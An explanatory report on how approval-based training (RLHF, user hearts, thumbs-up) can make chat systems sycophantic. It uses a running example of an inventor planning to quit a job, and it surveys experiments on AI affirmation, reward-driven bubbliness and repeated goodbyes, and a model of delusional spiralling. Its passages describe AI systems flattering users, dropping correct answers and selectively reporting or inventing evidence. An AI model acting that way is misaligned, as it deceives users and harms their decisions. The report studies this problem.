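# Can AI systems designed to please their users recognise and avoid harming them?

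## How chat systems come to be designed to please

A chat system is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. People use such systems to write code and letters, look things up, and talk about their private lives. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less often even a year earlier.

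Companies that build chat systems decide how the systems should answer partly by finding out which answers people like. This is a sensible way to make a useful product, since the answers people dislike are often bad. But people may also like an answer that leaves them worse off, so a system designed this way could harm them and be rated highly for it. The question is whether such a system can notice that it is harming a user, and whether it then says so and stops.

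### From predicting text to answering questions

A modern chat system is built on a language model, a program that takes some text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls such a model a "conditional distribution over completions". The program produces an answer by drawing from these probabilities one small piece of text at a time. Developers get the probabilities by pre-training the model, which means adjusting it until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of web pages and other writing.

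At this stage the model makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper, because its training text contains both patterns. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. OpenAI describes two parts. The company first fine-tunes the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, written by people and by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and those like the lower-rated ones less likely.

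### How people's choices become a score

Reinforcement learning needs a rating for every response, but nobody has a formula for a good conversational answer. People can say which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback builds the ratings from these choices. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the approach to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained game-playing and robotic agents from pairwise human preferences. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to language models and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

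A rater sees a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one. Training needs far more ratings than people could affordably supply, so developers use the marked pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model is itself a language model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

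The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is a statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. If answer A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the rater chooses it is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Developers adjust the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The calculation does not include the raters' reasons. One rater may pick an answer because it is accurate and another because it is flattering, and both choices raise the scores of similar answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call these data "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous".

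From then on the reward model stands in for the raters. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the average score up. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with, so that what they maximise is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β is a number they choose. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. It restrains change of every kind, though, and does nothing in particular to separate a move towards accuracy from a move towards flattery.

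Developers can vary this process, but raters' choices still drive the result. They can repeat the cycle, collecting fresh comparisons of the updated assistant's answers and using them to refine the reward model. In direct preference optimisation, they skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant on the marked pairs themselves.

### Where users' own reactions come in

These raters are usually paid and follow written guidelines. Users also judge answers, without pay, when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In this report, "approval" means any sign that a user or rater liked an answer, such as giving it a thumbs-up or choosing it over another.

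*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what happens when a company trains on such reactions. The researchers worked on Meta AI, the chat system of Facebook's parent company. Its users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and they do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million examples, raising the share of hearted messages to 10% so that there would be enough to learn from, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant, all with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score. The weight on the predicted probability of a heart was zero in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate one and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

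To compare them, the researchers ran an A/B test, a trial in which a company randomly assigns live users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. Both increases were small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per thousand messages to about 1.1 and 1.28. The 9.7% increase is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and that calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent several. The evidence for the 28% increase is much stronger. But the average helpfulness score fell by 16% in the aggressive version, compared with 4% in the moderate one.

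The most visible change was a "more positive and bubbly" tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart as a conversation closes, so farewells had scored well. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the aggressive version, which sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who had given no sign of leaving. Nobody at Meta had written an instruction to be bubbly or to say goodbye. Han and colleagues also found that their heart-predicting model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which is unsurprising because they had trained it to predict hearts.

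Companies also use approval to choose which version to release. OpenAI tries promising versions on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. At Meta, Han and colleagues tested their heart-predicting model on ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly for hearts. The model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that live users left. The researchers propose using the score, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to hold back releases that users would like less. Users' approval can therefore shape a chat system's manner even if no one trained it on their reactions, because the versions they liked less never reached the public.

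### Approval among other signals

Present-day training rewards more than pleasing users. OpenAI's list of things it rewards begins with whether answers are correct and helpful, and also includes whether they are safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. For some tasks, such as mathematics, a program can check the result, and Liu and colleagues count these verifiable rewards among the recent extensions of the method.

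Developers now rely a good deal on written principles to shape how their systems behave. OpenAI publishes a document on intended behaviour, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target to train towards and evaluate against. Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for Claude, and uses Claude to generate training data from it: conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses in keeping with it, and rankings of possible responses. These rankings can replace human raters' choices. Separately, Anthropic trained Claude on model-written documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, and found that the resulting improvement in behaviour persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that it tried to make GPT-6 Astra better behaved at stages ranging from choosing the mix of pre-training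 text to grading answers during reinforcement learning.

Human judgments are still used in training. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training". In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document accompanying the model's release, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. OpenAI states that the training data for GPT-5.6 include information that users and human trainers provide or generate. It is hard to tell from outside how much these human contributions influence the models. OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weighting of its reward signals shapes the finished model, but its account of those signals does not give the weights.

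Both companies also say that they do not want flattery. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from "pleasing the user" and say they want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. Here, "designed to please" means that people's approval helped determine how a system answers, whatever its makers intended. OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that the Model Spec rules out. For example, in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more ready to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

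### A plan to leave a job

The example used throughout is imagined. A user with a steady job has an idea for a device that is supposed to halve the cost of heating a house. The idea is doubtful, since there is no working prototype and an engineer would want to see measurements before believing the claim. Over many evenings, the user tells a chat system about a plan to resign and live on savings while developing the device, each time adding some detail and asking what the system thinks.

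The system might praise the boldness of the plan and help draft the resignation letter, or it might ask for measurements and suggest testing the device in one house before the user gives up a salary. A user hoping for encouragement could well be disappointed by the second reply and give it a low rating. The user rates the reply that evening, but the consequences of resigning may take a year to show. Sharma and colleagues note that most collections of preference data capture what people want in the short term, so training on them may not serve people's long-term interests. A system that discouraged every risky plan would not solve this problem, because the device might work and a cautious reply might talk the user out of a very good decision.

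### The pessimistic argument

A pessimist about systems of this kind can reason as follows.

1. Some answers that users approve of harm them.
2. Training and commercial selection favour the answers that users approve of.
3. The system lacks the information or the self-knowledge to notice the harm.
4. Where it does notice, it is rewarded for carrying on.

The conclusion is that such a system, left as it is, will neither recognise the harm nor avoid it.

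By this argument, praising the inventor's plan wins approval but hurts the inventor. Training and the choice of which version to release have already made praise the likely reply. The system cannot tell from what the inventor types in the evenings that things are going badly. Even if the inventor gives a sign of trouble, such as mentioning that the savings are nearly gone, praising the plan still gets the better rating.

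The premises concern people, companies and their training methods, and what a language model can detect, and each could be false independently of the others. Evidence that systems do notice harm would count against premise 3 but leave open whether they act on it. The words "left as it is" also matter, because someone could grant all four premises and still reply that the fault lies in particular design choices, such as which reactions a company rewards and how soon it collects them, which the company could change. The following sections test each premise, and that reply, against experiments, records of real conversations and documented failures.

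## Telling harmful pleasing from good service

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that people approve of some answers that harm them. People also approve of answers that are accurate, clear and kind, so anyone testing the premise needs a way to tell the harmful answers from the good ones. This requires separate definitions of sycophancy, which is a fault in an answer, and harm, which happens in the user's life. The two often occur together, but an answer can flatter the user without doing any damage, or do a great deal of damage despite being honest.

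### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers first studied sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests, using questions with known answers. In factual sycophancy, which is fairly easy to count, a model answers correctly, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model switches to the user's wrong answer.

Many questions people ask about their own lives have no correct answer to check a reply against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming the users themselves, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the system replies "You did what's right for you". A test that looked only for agreement would not flag this reply, because it contradicts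 what the user said, but it still gives the user the reassurance they were probably hoping for. Affirmation counts as sycophancy only when it is undue, since many people who worry that they did something wrong did not.

A system can be sycophantic without praising the user. People want approval, but they also want not to be imposed on. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduces a framework for measuring social sycophancy, therefore counts withholding a correction the user needs as sycophancy. If the inventor asks for help with the resignation letter, a system that polishes the wording without comment may also be sycophantic.

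In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted the behaviours that 70 papers had studied as sycophancy. They sorted them by whether the answer affirms the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or indirectly. Their categories are below, with examples from the inventor's case and the number of papers that covered each. Some papers covered several.

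| What the answer affirms | Openly | Indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that someone could check | Drops a correct doubt about the savings when the inventor objects (44 papers) | Plans production without mentioning that nobody has measured the savings (11) |
| An opinion or preference | Agrees that job security is overrated (30) | Gives only the arguments for resigning (16) |
| Abilities or character | Calls the inventor a brilliant engineer (12) | Holds the design to a lower standard than it would a stranger's (1) |
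| Feelings | Endorses the inventor's anger at a doubting friend, whatever the friend did (11) | Leaves out bad news to keep the mood up (5) |

Researchers have mostly studied open agreement with false facts, and results for one category of sycophancy may not carry over to another. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. A company could truthfully report that it had reduced sycophancy even if the inventor were no better off.

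Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% of them agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. The average of all the ratings was a very reliable guide to how the group ranked the behaviours (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but a single expert's ratings were a poor guide (0.18). On average, the experts thought that affirming a user's position was about equally sycophantic whether a model did it openly (1.13) or indirectly (1.20). When a model affirmed the person instead, open forms scored 1.15 and indirect ones 0.14, which is close to neutral. These indirect forms include leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings, which could harm the inventor more than any of the other behaviours.

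### Warmth, agreement and changing an answer

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose calling a response sycophantic when three conditions all hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of their own abilities; the response moves towards that cue; and the move makes the response less trustworthy, for example because it drops a relevant fact, lets a doubtful premise pass or sounds surer than the evidence allows. Politeness alone does not move a response towards the cue. Empathy and justified agreement may, but they do not make it less accurate. If the system tells the inventor that it must be exciting to have an idea like this, its answer is no less trustworthy. If it adds that the device is sure to sell, when nobody has built a working one, all three conditions hold.

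Tone and content also had different effects in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Whether a reply affirmed readers changed how far they thought themselves in the right, but whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference. Developers may find tone and content harder to separate, since Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be warm also made them more sycophantic.

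A system may also be right to change its answer because of something the user said. If the inventor provides an engineer's measurements from ten houses, the system should judge the device more favourably. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the useful process by which a model revises its answer in light of information in the conversation. Updating becomes sycophancy when the model gives the user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves as evidence.

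Researchers gave four recent models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models often followed the claim even when it came from someone other than the user, and they followed an apparently expert source more often than the user. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user's opinion does seem to have some extra influence.

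If Shapira and colleagues are right, sycophancy will be hard to remove without also making models less responsive to reliable sources. On a mix of questions in which the suggested answer was correct half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus adopted it in only 27% of cases and Sonnet in 98%. When the researchers disabled a small set of internal weights that supported sycophancy in openly available models, those models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A system that never defers to the inventor might therefore also disregard the measurements.

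### Two complaints about the word

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to calling language models sycophantic, because a sycophant flatters to gain something and a language model has no interests to advance. They prefer "complacent", meaning that the model tends to leave whatever the user says unchallenged. They also worry that people who think of the model as a flatterer may try to correct how it behaves and overlook the developers and reward signals that encouraged it to agree.

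Some evidence supports calling these systems "complacent" rather than "sycophantic". Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim swayed the answers by a similar amount in both cases. A human flatterer would presumably stop if the user couldn't see the answer. However, the experiment covered multiple-choice questions, not praise. "Complacent" also fits a system that overlooks an inventor's missing prototype better than one that calls the inventor a visionary unprompted, since unprompted praise is more than a failure to object. Ye and colleagues keep the word "sycophancy" for a pattern in a model's outputs, without assuming any motive, and it has the same meaning here.

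The other complaint, from Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, is that researchers call answers sycophantic without asking people whether they see them that way. None of the measures they reviewed included this check, and they suggest a term such as "agreeableness bias" for what those measures detect.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, have since partly addressed this complaint. They had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else and rate the chatbot. Perceived sycophancy had three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Readers tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, while reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. If users react as these readers did, their ratings will discourage obsequiousness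 much more than uncritical agreement with a bad plan.

People may judge flattery differently when it is directed at them, though, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions that benchmark differences between models do not by themselves show how users experience those models in everyday use. Whether users perceive flattery also cannot settle whether an answer does harm, because those who fail to notice it may be the ones it misleads most.

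### What it means to harm a satisfied user

Ye and colleagues quote a California bill that defines sycophancy by its effects. Under the bill, behaviour is "excessively sycophantic" if it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Anyone applying such a definition needs to explain what the harm is. The obvious place to start is welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them over time, as distinct from how pleased they are now.

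The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out three families of theory. Suppose the system praises the inventor's plan, the inventor resigns, and the device does not work. A hedonist, who thinks welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, would add up both across the inventor's life. The evenings of praise were pleasant, but a year of worry about money very probably outweighs them. A desire theorist would ask how far the inventor's desires were satisfied. The inventor got the praise he or she wanted, but wanted a working device much more. On one version of the theory, the best life is the one a person would want if fully informed. An inventor who knew how the device would perform might well have wanted to keep the job. An objective-list theorist holds that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in themselves. By that standard, the inventor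 loses something as soon as the praise creates a false picture of the device, even before the money runs out.

On all three theories, the ruined inventor is worse off. They differ on flattery that never comes to light. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without their knowing that it wasn't real. Similarly, an inventor with a private income might tinker happily for forty years, believing the system's assurances that the device is nearly ready. A hedonist can find little wrong with that life. A desire theorist can object that the device never worked, and an objective-list theorist can object that the inventor never knew the truth. The pessimist does not have to settle this dispute, because the first premise requires only that harm occurs in some cases, and the ruined inventor is harmed on all three theories.

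Researchers who study transcripts can seldom follow a user's life for a year. Sharma and colleagues therefore work with a narrower idea, situational disempowerment. It can take three forms, each a matter of degree:

1. the person holds false beliefs about how things are;
2. the person makes inauthentic value judgments, meaning ones untrue to his or her own values;
3. the person acts against those values.

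A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions. The researchers use "values" to mean principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. The inventor might come to believe that the savings are proven. Or the inventor might see the device accurately but, after many evenings of talk about boldness, start to dismiss the family's security, which had always mattered more. Or the inventor might see the facts accurately and hold on to the same values, but still send colleagues a scornful letter the system drafted, which expresses nothing the inventor feels.

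Deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. When patients defer to doctors, this creates what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential, because a doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Patients are actually disempowered only if they end up with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that conflict with their own values. Losing a skill need not be disempowering either. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars may see the world as accurately as before. Losing the habit of asking whether anyone had tested a claim would be different for the inventor, who needs that habit to see the situation accurately.

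Disempowerment and loss of welfare don't always occur together. An honest, well-argued warning might keep the inventor in a job that turns out to be miserable, and a false belief may never make the person who holds it worse off. So disempowerment is best treated as a warning sign of harm. People who think knowledge and autonomy are good in themselves can also count it as one kind of harm.

### Four hard cases

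Suppose a user who has to give a speech in an hour pastes in the text and asks whether it is any good. The argument is weak in the middle, but there is no time to rebuild it. A reply that praises the strong opening and wishes the user luck omits this weakness, so a strict reader of Li and colleagues' rule might mark it down. It is still good service if the praise is true, because the user could not act on the criticism. The reply should mention a wrong date in the second paragraph, however, because the user can fix it in seconds. Calling the speech flawless would be a white lie, and OpenAI's position on white lies has changed. Ye and colleagues quote an April 2025 version of its Model Spec that does not allow even white lies, and a December 2025 version in which OpenAI objects to taking them too far, such as when they are against the user's best interest.

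Suppose a novelist sends an AI system a chapter and asks to hear only what works. The novelist asked for a one-sided answer and knows they will get one, so a list of real strengths does not mislead them, though invented strengths would. But if the novelist then writes that this settles it and the manuscript goes to publishers tomorrow, they are treating a partial answer as a full one, and the system should at least mention that it has withheld its criticisms.

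Some adults know that a system flatters them and want it to. They need not believe anything false, so by Sharma and colleagues' definition nothing has yet gone wrong. But knowing about an influence may not stop it from working. Cheng and colleagues found that telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not weaken its effect, although no one was warned that the reply was flattering. Flattery may also strengthen the wish for more of it. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more of it every morning. Taking it would satisfy many desires, yet it is hard to see why anyone should start. Flattery would be much like this drug for a user who had stopped enjoying it but could not do without it.

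Finally, the user may be right. Suppose the device does halve heating costs. A system that agrees after seeing good measurements is right to do so, but one that agrees without evidence has made a lucky guess. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves true. By that standard the lucky guess is sycophantic even though it did no harm, because harm depends on what follows. A careful reply could also do harm without being sycophantic, if it talked the inventor out of a device that would have made a fortune.

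### Would the user endorse it later?

A single test might replace all of these: whether the user would be glad of the answer later, when better informed. Under this test the user, not the company, judges the answer, and the user's mood at the time doesn't decide the result. Sharma and colleagues use a similar test. They chose their three kinds of disempowerment because each can lead people to act in ways they might regret, and they treat expressions of regret as a sign that disempowerment has occurred.

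Users may endorse a system's advice because the system has influenced their judgement. If a system encourages an inventor to resign from a job and spends a year saying that doubters lack vision, the inventor may run out of money, blame the doubters and still call resigning the best decision of a lifetime. That endorsement would be sincere, but it would not be evidence that the advice was good.

One repair is to make "informed" cover the influence as well as the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* discusses a similar condition for nudges, ways of presenting choices that steer people without removing any option. On this view, a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, once aware of it, they would reject the influence and escape its effect. So one would show the inventor the year's transcripts, explain that training had rewarded agreement, and ask again. One could also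 go by the values the inventor held before the conversations began.

These repairs improve the test but do not make it decisive. People also change their values for good reasons, and an earlier self can be a poor judge. The entry on well-being describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and could now leave to work as a cook or gardener. He stays because he has no conception of any other life, so his preference is weak evidence of where he would be better off. Full information may not be enough either. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be the best life for her. Luck also distorts the answer, since an inventor who got rich is likely to forgive having been flattered.

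Whether people later endorse acting on an answer is therefore better used as evidence of harm than as a definition of it. Regret is stronger evidence than contentment, because flattery encourages people to feel that they did the right thing, and those who regret following it do so despite the flattery. The absence of complaints proves very little because, as Sharma and colleagues note, people who regret acting on an answer may never return to the conversation to say so.

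### The charge of paternalism

If a company trains its system to give a different answer from the one users prefer, the company may seem to be overruling adults about their own lives. The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism gives three conditions for it: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because it believes this will be good for the other person.

A system that declines to praise an inventor's plan does not interfere with anyone, since the inventor can still resign and knows more when deciding. Flattering people for their own good comes closer to paternalism, because it withholds something they may need to know. The entry's examples of paternalism include doctors who do not tell patients the truth about their condition and a teacher who is less than honest with a student about the student's limited talent for philosophy.

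The charge of paternalism has more force against a system that won't help with the resignation letter until the inventor has tested the device, or that keeps changing the subject to the benefits of a steady salary. Philosophers distinguish weak paternalism, which interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, from strong paternalism, which also overrides the ends. The inventor wants a device that works, so a request for measurements serves that purpose, while a lecture on the importance of security replaces it with someone else's. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* draws a related distinction between judging people mistaken by a standard within their own point of view and by one wholly outside it. Sharma and colleagues similarly warn that an AI that substitutes its value judgments for the user's risks disempowering the user, however good the intention.

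A theory of welfare also does not settle how far to interfere. One can believe that the inventor would be better off keeping the job and that nobody should stand in the way of resigning. A company cannot avoid the question by staying neutral, because its chat system must have some default manner. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the case for nudges, argue that any way of arranging choices makes some of them more likely, and Sunstein adds that officials who arrange choices should not hide it. A company could likewise publish what it trains its system to say unasked, and let users who want only praise ask for it, as the novelist did. The system could then tell the inventor that nobody has measured the savings, offer to help plan a trial in one house and, if the inventor still wants to resign, write a good letter.

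## Evidence that people are harmed by answers they like

To support the first premise, researchers need to find answers that people liked and that also harmed them. Experiments can show that an answer changed what someone believed or intended, but they are short and, for ethical reasons, avoid serious harm. Records of real conversations include serious harm, but it is hard to tell from them whether the answers caused it. The case for the premise therefore depends on whether the experiments and the records support the same conclusion.

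### How readily chat systems take the user's side

In the first part of their work on social sycophancy, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other developers. The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. GPT-4o then labelled each answer as openly endorsing the user's action, openly rejecting it or doing neither. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among the answers that openly endorsed or rejected the action.

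According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this figure is a difference in percentage points. People endorsed the action in 39% of the answers that took a side. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues lists rates for the models of between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87%. That average is about 48 points above the human rate and more than double it, whereas a 49% increase would have raised the rate only to 58%.

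Most answers from both people and models took no side. Across all answers, the models openly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and people 12%, though two of the smaller models did so no more often than people. The difference was larger for criticism, with people openly rejecting the user's action in 19% of their answers and the models in about 3%. The main effect of taking a problem to one of these models instead of a forum was therefore a lower chance of being told you were wrong. However, popular Reddit comments may be harsher than a friend's advice, so the human figures are not an ideal.

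The other two datasets contain behaviour that is harder to defend. One consists of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The researchers selected posts with that verdict, so the human rate is necessarily zero, and any independent judge would disagree with some of the verdicts. But disagreeing with half of them is no better than chance, and the researchers found similar results when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead.

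The last dataset has 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception, illegality and self-harm. Each is a single sentence taken from a longer post, so the models had little context. In one, the writer considers pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that took a side. Averages ranged from 22% for Alibaba's Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 took a side on only 8% of the statements.

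The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models, so the rates are a poor guide to what a user would encounter today. But findings about how an affirming answer affects the person who reads it do not go out of date when a company releases a new model.

### What affirmation does to the person who receives it

Cheng and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 2,405 participants, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, someone at a family Christmas tells their parents that their wife is pregnant, three weeks after the host's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply saying that they either were or were not in the wrong. They then rated how far they had been in the right and how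 willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

In the third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how participants who received affirmation differed from those who received disapproval.

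| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral replies | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated the affirming chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. So people preferred the answers that made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise, as described in the first premise.

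Neither a neutral style nor an AI label reduced the effect of affirmation, even though participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. The effect was stronger on participants who saw the adviser as objective. Affirmation may work partly by keeping attention on the user. The affirming chatbot in the live experiment raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten messages, according to the preprint.

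The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. They compared affirmation with disapproval, so they cannot show how much affirmation changed what people would have thought without advice. Some of the difference may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval.

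It is also unclear how many participants in the live chat were in the wrong. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as having left a sibling out of a small party. Some participants had therefore probably done nothing that called for an apology, and for them the disapproving chatbot was the misleading one. Most people who had considered the imagined disputes thought the user was in the wrong, so those disputes are better evidence that affirmation strengthens mistaken judgments, while the live chat is better evidence that it influences what people think about their own lives.

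Finally, the experiments mostly measured intentions. In the closest measure of behaviour, participants in the imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody sent the messages. After the live chat, the researchers told participants that they had assigned the chatbot's opinion in advance, so any later reconciliation, or lack of one, would have been weak evidence about the chatbot's influence.

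*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made participants more inclined to rate themselves above average on desirable traits. Participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether only gullible people are at risk. It uses a mathematical model of a user who always draws the correct conclusion from the evidence as he or she understands it. To apply the model to the inventor, suppose that the device does not halve heating costs, and that the inventor begins by thinking it equally likely that it does or doesn't. Each round of conversation has four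 steps.

1. The inventor states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief. An inventor who is 70% sure that the device works says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. If it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is sycophantic, it reports whatever will most increase the inventor's confidence in the opinion just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
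4. The inventor takes the report to be impartial and updates his or her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Each report in favour of the device raises the odds that it works by a factor of 1.5 (60/40), and each report against it lowers them by the same factor. An inventor who starts at even odds becomes more than 99% sure once favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by twelve, because the odds are then 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130 to 1. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of several levels of sycophancy, and called a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user became 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds.

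With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies, and when it was always sycophantic, half of all users ended up sure of the falsehood. The chatbot in this model only supports the user's latest remark, without aiming to convince anyone that the device works. But if the first few reports happen to favour the device, the inventor becomes more likely to say that it works, which brings more favourable reports. A chatbot that made up claims at random, whatever the user had said, caused fewer spirals, so agreement did harm beyond that of the false information.

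Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to allow the chatbot to report only true evidence. This made spirals less common but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still mislead the inventor by choosing which true evidence to report. When the inventor says that the device works, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports this, so the chatbot can report supporting evidence 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time.

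The other remedy was to warn users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that they could estimate how sycophantic it was and discount its reports accordingly. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the chatbot agreed so often that users noticed. Even the two remedies together did not remove the risk. For users who had been warned, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

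In this simulation, the user learns about the world only from the chatbot, whereas a real inventor could ask an engineer or read the gas meter. Simulated users who began with more confidence in the truth also spiralled less often. The simulation shows that agreement can mislead people who are neither foolish nor prone to wishful thinking, but it cannot show how many people are misled this way.

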